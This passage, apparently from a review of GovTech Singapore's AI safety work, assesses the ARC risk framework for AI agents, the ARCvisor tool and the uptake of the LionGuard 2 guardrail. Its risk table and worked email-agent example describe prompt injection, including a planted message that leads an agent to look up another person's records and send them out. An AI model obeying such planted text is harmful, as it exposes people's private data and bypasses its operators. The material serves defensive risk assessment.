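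| Source | Risk | How it could happen here | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component: instructions | Outside text mixed into the instructions | The model takes a sentence in an email for an order from the developer | Mark off outside text and tell the model to treat it only as data |
| Design: access | Permissions that are too broad | The agent can open every mailbox but needs only one | Grant only the permissions that the task requires |
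| Capability: files and data | Prompt injection, meaning planted text that redirects the model | An attacker hides instructions in an attachment | Scan unknown files and filter for injection attempts |
| Capability: files and data | Exposure of sensitive data | A reply includes details of someone else's case | Withhold personal data unless the agent strictly needs it |
| Capability: official communication | Inaccurate promises | The agent confirms a refund that the rules do not allow | Use templates and require human approval on sensitive matters |

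Few agencies could put every control in place, so the agency next decides which risks matter by scoring each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. In the paper's example of a research agent, a risk needs controls only if it scores at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Suppose the email agency gives prompt injection 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, the scores that Khoo and colleagues give to injection through websites, and gives inaccurate promises 4 and 3. With the same thresholds, the agency needs controls for prompt injection but not for inaccurate promises.

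The fact-checking example on the website uses a different rule from the paper's. It multiplies the two scores and keeps any risk above 9, so inaccurate promises, at 12, would stay on the list. A severe but unlikely failure, with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2, would also stay, but the paper's rule would drop it. Each organisation sets its own thresholds, and a public agency would be wise to check whether its rule drops rare disasters.

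This filtering cuts the research agent's applicable risks from 38 to 10, which require 17 controls. The paper's second example, a coding agent, starts with 48 applicable risks, two more than the whole register contains, so the examples probably date from an earlier draft.

The last step is to ask what could still go wrong. For the email agent, the greatest danger probably comes from its combined ability to read untrusted text, reach private data and write to outsiders. An attacker could send a message telling the agent to look up another person's records and send them back. The register lists risks one source at a time, and Khoo and colleagues leave risks from combined capabilities to this final check. A developer who works through the table row by row could therefore miss how the risks combine. Having a person approve any reply that contains personal data would block this attack, though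 the agent would then save less time.

### What ARCvisor automates

ARCvisor is a web tool that carries out most of these steps. The user links to the agent's public code or fills in a form, and an LLM drafts a description of the system and suggests its capabilities. The tool then uses fixed rules to look up the matching risks and controls in the register, so two agents with the same capabilities start from the same list. A stronger LLM scores each risk for the particular application and explains the score. The user checks and corrects each stage, sets the thresholds, records which controls are in place and exports a report for auditors.

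Foo, Khoo and Lee's *ARCvisor* reports a small internal pilot in which governance and engineering staff used the tool on real agents that GovTech was considering deploying. Participants rated it an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy, and all of them said it took less than half the time of a manual assessment. The time savings are the participants' own estimates, and the paper does not give the number of participants.

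One participant reported that ARCvisor had missed a capability of his system. This error matters more than a poor score for a single risk, because the assessment then omits every risk tied to that capability unless the user notices. A better test would compare ARCvisor's list with one that independent security experts drew up for the same agents.

### Whether the framework prevents failures

ARC has been shown to organise risk assessment, but not yet to reduce failures. Khoo and colleagues describe it as having "no empirical evaluation yet" when they compare it with other frameworks, and they leave the validation of its risks and controls to future work. They back each risk in the register with a real incident or an academic study, which is good evidence that such failures happen but not that the recommended controls prevent them. The ARCvisor pilot measured speed and satisfaction, but not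 whether the assessed agents later failed less often.

The team's case for the ARC framework is mainly practical. Assessing every agent individually would be too much work for a large organisation to sustain. The main alternatives come from cybersecurity and ask developers to work out how an attacker might exploit each part of a system. GovTech Singapore's *Why the ARC Framework?* calls this onerous for people without security training, but most developers can say whether their agent sends email or runs code. They can also look up the controls before they start building, which is easier than adding them afterwards. Simple agents get lighter treatment but still have to meet the baseline, and the governance team can add new risks as incidents occur. Singapore's national framework for AI agents refers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for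 agentic AI*.

This is a reasonable case for using ARC before there is evidence that it works. The rival frameworks in the comparison haven't been formally evaluated either, and many of ARC's controls are standard security practice, such as limiting permissions, keeping logs and running code in isolation. Organisations have good reason to adopt those whether or not ARC recommends them. There is no proof yet that teams who use the framework choose better controls, or apply them more consistently, than teams who rely on an ordinary security review.

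The team has tested agent-related behaviour with CIRCLE, a benchmark that checks how models that can run code handle requests that could use up a computer's processing time, memory or storage. Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, found that seven OpenAI and Google models rarely refused these requests, with the most cautious refusing about 7%. The requests stayed within the limits that providers normally set, so running one was not always a mistake. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that the benchmark reports no measure of agreement between raters.

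CIRCLE supports the view that running code should have its own controls, but it tests models without ARC's controls in place. The team could test the framework directly with AgentDojo, a benchmark cited by Khoo and colleagues that subjects agents to prompt injection while they carry out ordinary tasks. It could run the same agent with and without the recommended controls, then count the attacks that succeed and the legitimate tasks that the agent no longer completes.

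## Who has used the releases

Evidence that other people use the team's work comes in five kinds, and each can prove something different:

- Deployment in government shows that a release runs in real services, though agencies may use it only because it is the default.
- Inclusion in official guidance shows that policymakers think a release worth recommending, but not that organisations follow the recommendation.
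- Downloads show that someone fetched the files, but not who did so or why.
- Research can show how well a release works if outsiders run it themselves. A citation shows only that they know about it.
- Interest abroad shows that a release has a reputation outside Singapore, which may or may not lead to use.

LionGuard 2 has the best evidence of testing by outsiders, and ARC has a clear place in official guidance.

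### Government services

Tan and colleagues write that LionGuard 2 is "actively deployed within the Singapore Government" and that this demonstrates "practical efficacy at scale". They do not give the number of applications or messages, or say how often the guardrail flags harmless text in live use. Agencies use it through Sentinel, part of AI Guardian. The deployment is good evidence that the classifier is fast and cheap enough to run on real traffic, but little evidence of its accuracy.

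It is also hard to tell how many agencies chose LionGuard 2 over an alternative, because developers who use PlatformAI get Sentinel's guardrails by default. The number of agencies that switch LionGuard 2 off, or raise its threshold after complaints, would be more informative than the number that have it on.

### The national framework for AI agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is guidance for organisations that want to deploy AI agents. Version 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June, draws on ARC in two ways.

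IMDA's diagram of an agent's components shows a model that plans and reasons, with instructions, memory and tools around it. A footnote says that IMDA adapted the diagram from ARC, from the cybersecurity agency CSA's draft guide to securing agents, and from Anthropic's *Building Effective Agents*. The components clearly overlap with ARC's own list, but the footnote does not separate the three contributions, and many descriptions of agents use similar parts.

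IMDA also prints a short table of sample controls, such as giving each agent only the tools it needs, and refers organisations to CSA's draft guide and ARC for "a more comprehensive list". An annex of further reading lists ARC twice, under the risks of agents and under technical controls.

The edition that IMDA published in January 2026 already had the same credit, the same pointer and both annex entries. Its only two entries under technical controls were CSA's guide and ARC. The May revision, which drew on feedback from more than 60 companies, kept both and added six alternatives from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

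IMDA's approach to assessing risk differs from ARC's, which starts from an agent's capabilities. IMDA asks organisations to weigh factors such as access to sensitive data, whether actions can be reversed and how much the agent decides for itself. Its nearest equivalent to ARC's capabilities is the "action-space", the range of actions an agent can take, for which it cites the World Economic Forum. It also recommends threat modelling, the attacker-focused analysis that the team designed ARC partly to avoid, and refers organisations to CSA for instructions.

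The recommendation is also not an outside endorsement, because IMDA and GovTech both answer to MDDI, and IMDA thanks GovTech for its feedback on the framework. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) confirms that IMDA took comments from government agencies and companies. Still, the recommendation gives ARC a much wider audience than GovTech's own developers, since the guidance is for any organisation that builds or buys agents.

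GovTech also appears in version 1.5 as a case study, which does not mention ARC. The case study describes how GovTech introduced coding agents to its own staff, starting with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025 and adding Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, the agents could work only on lower-risk systems and could not connect to outside tools. GovTech meanwhile built central logging and tested a way to connect agents to approved tools from an isolated environment. It then began extending access to developers in other agencies. These steps fit ARC's advice on permissions, monitoring and isolation, but they are also ordinary security practice. GovTech may still have used ARC, since a short case study may leave out the method behind it, but the most detailed public account of GovTech's own agents is not evidence that it did.

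### Download counts

On 17 June 2026, GovTech's page on Hugging Face showed these counts for its seven models:

| Model | Downloads shown |
|---|---|
| Off-topic guardrail, cross-encoder | 833 |
| LionGuard 2 | 236 |
| LionGuard 2 Lite | 29 |
| Off-topic guardrail, bi-encoder | 25 |
| LionGuard 1 | 8 |
| LionGuard 2.1 | 3 |
| Safety-tuned SEA-LION 2.1 | 2 |

Hugging Face counts downloads over roughly the last month, so these figures leave out earlier downloads. LionGuard 1, for example, had only 8 downloads but 10 likes, which accumulate over time.

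The download counts miss most of the use that matters to GovTech. An agency that sends messages to Sentinel adds no downloads, and neither does a developer who runs a saved copy of a model. The counts can also overstate interest, because an automated test that fetches a model each time it runs may add dozens of downloads for one person. This may help explain why one of the two off-topic models had 33 times as many downloads as the other, though both do the same job with similar accuracy on the team's tests.

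The off-topic guardrail's lead over LionGuard 2 is easier to understand, because the guardrail isn't specific to Singapore and developers can run it without buying embeddings from OpenAI.

By 27 August, LionGuard 2 had fallen to 100 downloads, while the Lite version had risen to 49 and LionGuard 2.1 to 32, according to the Hugging Face collection for the model by Tan and colleagues. Their combined total fell from 268 to 181, but with numbers this small, a handful of users could account for the whole change. The sample of training data released with LionGuard 2 had 33 downloads.

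### Researchers who ran LionGuard 2

Tan and colleagues released the classifier's weights to support research, and at least one outside group has used them. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) ran LionGuard 2 and other guardrails on prompts and chatbot replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The researchers come from Google, AI Singapore and VISTEC, a research institute in Thailand. They are independent of GovTech's team, though AI Singapore is a national programme and Singapore's National Research Foundation supported the work.

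They scored each guardrail by the area under its precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds. A perfect guardrail scores 100, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the percentage of texts that are harmful, or about 50 if half of them are. This avoids much of the problem with F1 on RabakBench, where flagging everything earns a high score.

The table gives results for two parts of the benchmark. The general part consists of items from existing English safety tests that people translated and edited. For the local part, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about their own countries, in their own language and in English. "Regional" is the average over the other seven languages.

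| Guardrail | General prompts: English | General prompts: regional | Local prompts: English | Local prompts: regional | General replies: English | General replies: regional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 85.6 | 72.7 | 95.8 | 78.5 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 84.7 | 88.1 | 77.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 95.3 | 86.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
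| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 86.6 | 75.6 | 67.2 | 60.7 |

The regional scores are a harsh test of LionGuard 2 because the team built it for only two of the seven languages, Malay and, in part, Tamil. The other five are Burmese, Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The English scores are a fairer test. LionGuard 2 is within a point of Qwen3Guard, a far larger model, on English prompts about local topics, and 8.5 points behind it on general English prompts.

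LionGuard 2's weakness on chatbot replies is more worrying. Even on English replies it trails Qwen3Guard by 17 points, and its average over all the reply tests, 56.4, is the lowest of any system in the comparison. A likely reason is that LionGuard 2 was trained mainly on forum comments and requests to chatbots. A polite, well-organised answer that explains how to do something harmful doesn't resemble either. This weakness would not show up on RabakBench, which also consists of comments and requests. Agencies that want to screen replies should first test LionGuard 2 on replies from their own application.

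Part of the low average comes from a third set of items, based on each country's taboos. Some of the prompts ask for misleading articles that present a taboo act as recommended. LionGuard 2 scored 47.8 on English replies to these prompts and 40.3 on replies in regional languages. Its six categories of harm don't include misinformation or breaches of local custom, so these scores partly reflect a difference in what the test and LionGuard 2 count as harmful.

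The benchmark represents Singapore through Tamil, LionGuard 2's weakest supported language, and does not include Singlish. The outside results are therefore not evidence for or against the team's main claim, that LionGuard 2 is unusually good at Singlish.

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) then introduced their own guardrail and compared it with LionGuard 2, among others. The comparison adds little new evidence about LionGuard 2, because its scores are identical to those the group had already published for the same items. The largest SEA-Guard model averaged 80.0 on prompts and 74.3 on replies, against 65.7 and 44.0 for LionGuard 2. The group had written the benchmark on which its model won, much as GovTech's team had with RabakBench and LionGuard 2.

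### Comparisons and citations

Tasawong and colleagues compare the design of their benchmark with RabakBench's, but their paper includes no RabakBench results. They object that RabakBench's texts come from online forums and so mostly show people talking to each other, not to an LLM. This is only partly right, since the GovTech team rewrote some of the forum posts as requests to a chatbot. Tasawong and colleagues also mark RabakBench's labels and translations as not verified by humans, which is largely right because people checked only samples of the LLMs' work.

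The same paper says that LionGuard 2 relies on translated English data, but most of LionGuard 2's training texts are comments from Singapore forums.

Some citations come from people who helped make the releases. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) mentions RabakBench and LionGuard 2 in its review of earlier work but runs neither. Roy Ka-Wei Lee of the Singapore University of Technology and Design co-authored that paper and both releases. Lee also helped create SGHateCheck, so LionGuard 2's high Singlish score on that benchmark is less independent than it may seem.

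Hu and colleagues also did not test another GovTech release, the safety-tuned SEA-LION, although a standard version was among their six language models. The standard version gave hateful replies to only 0.09% of hateful Singlish prompts, but to 26% once the researchers put two examples of toxic replies in the prompt. The study can't show whether the extra safety training would have helped.

RabakBench is easy to overlook outside Southeast Asia. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark with its own guardrail, uses six existing multilingual benchmarks for comparison, but not RabakBench. That is a mild sign of limited reach, since researchers who want broad language coverage have little reason to pick a test built around one country. The study of refusals in coding models criticizes CIRCLE. It is less clear whether outside researchers have run MinorBench, KnowOrNot or the off-topic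 models, or assessed an agent with ARC.

### Interest abroad

In August 2025 UNDP reported that Singapore would put Litmus and Sentinel on an open platform as part of its contribution to the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital cooperation. Policymakers around the world would be able to adapt the tools and build on them. The announcement invited other governments to contact GovTech but named none that had adopted either tool.

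Most of the other foreign interest is in IMDA's framework, so ARC benefits only indirectly. eGov AU, a blog about digital government, praises the framework as practical and highlights its list of agent components, which IMDA adapted from ARC and two other sources. Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, presents the framework as an answer to risks not foreseen in Singapore's earlier guidance, such as errors that spread across connected systems. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a paper of more than 180 pages that proposes a legal register of AI agents, devotes about a page to Singapore's policy. These accounts can lead readers to ARC, but none reports a foreign agency using it.

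Litmus would probably be easier for another government to adapt than LionGuard. That government could keep the idea of testing an application before launch and write its own hostile prompts. To build an equivalent of LionGuard, it would have to collect and label examples of local slang and insults, as GovTech's team did for Singapore.
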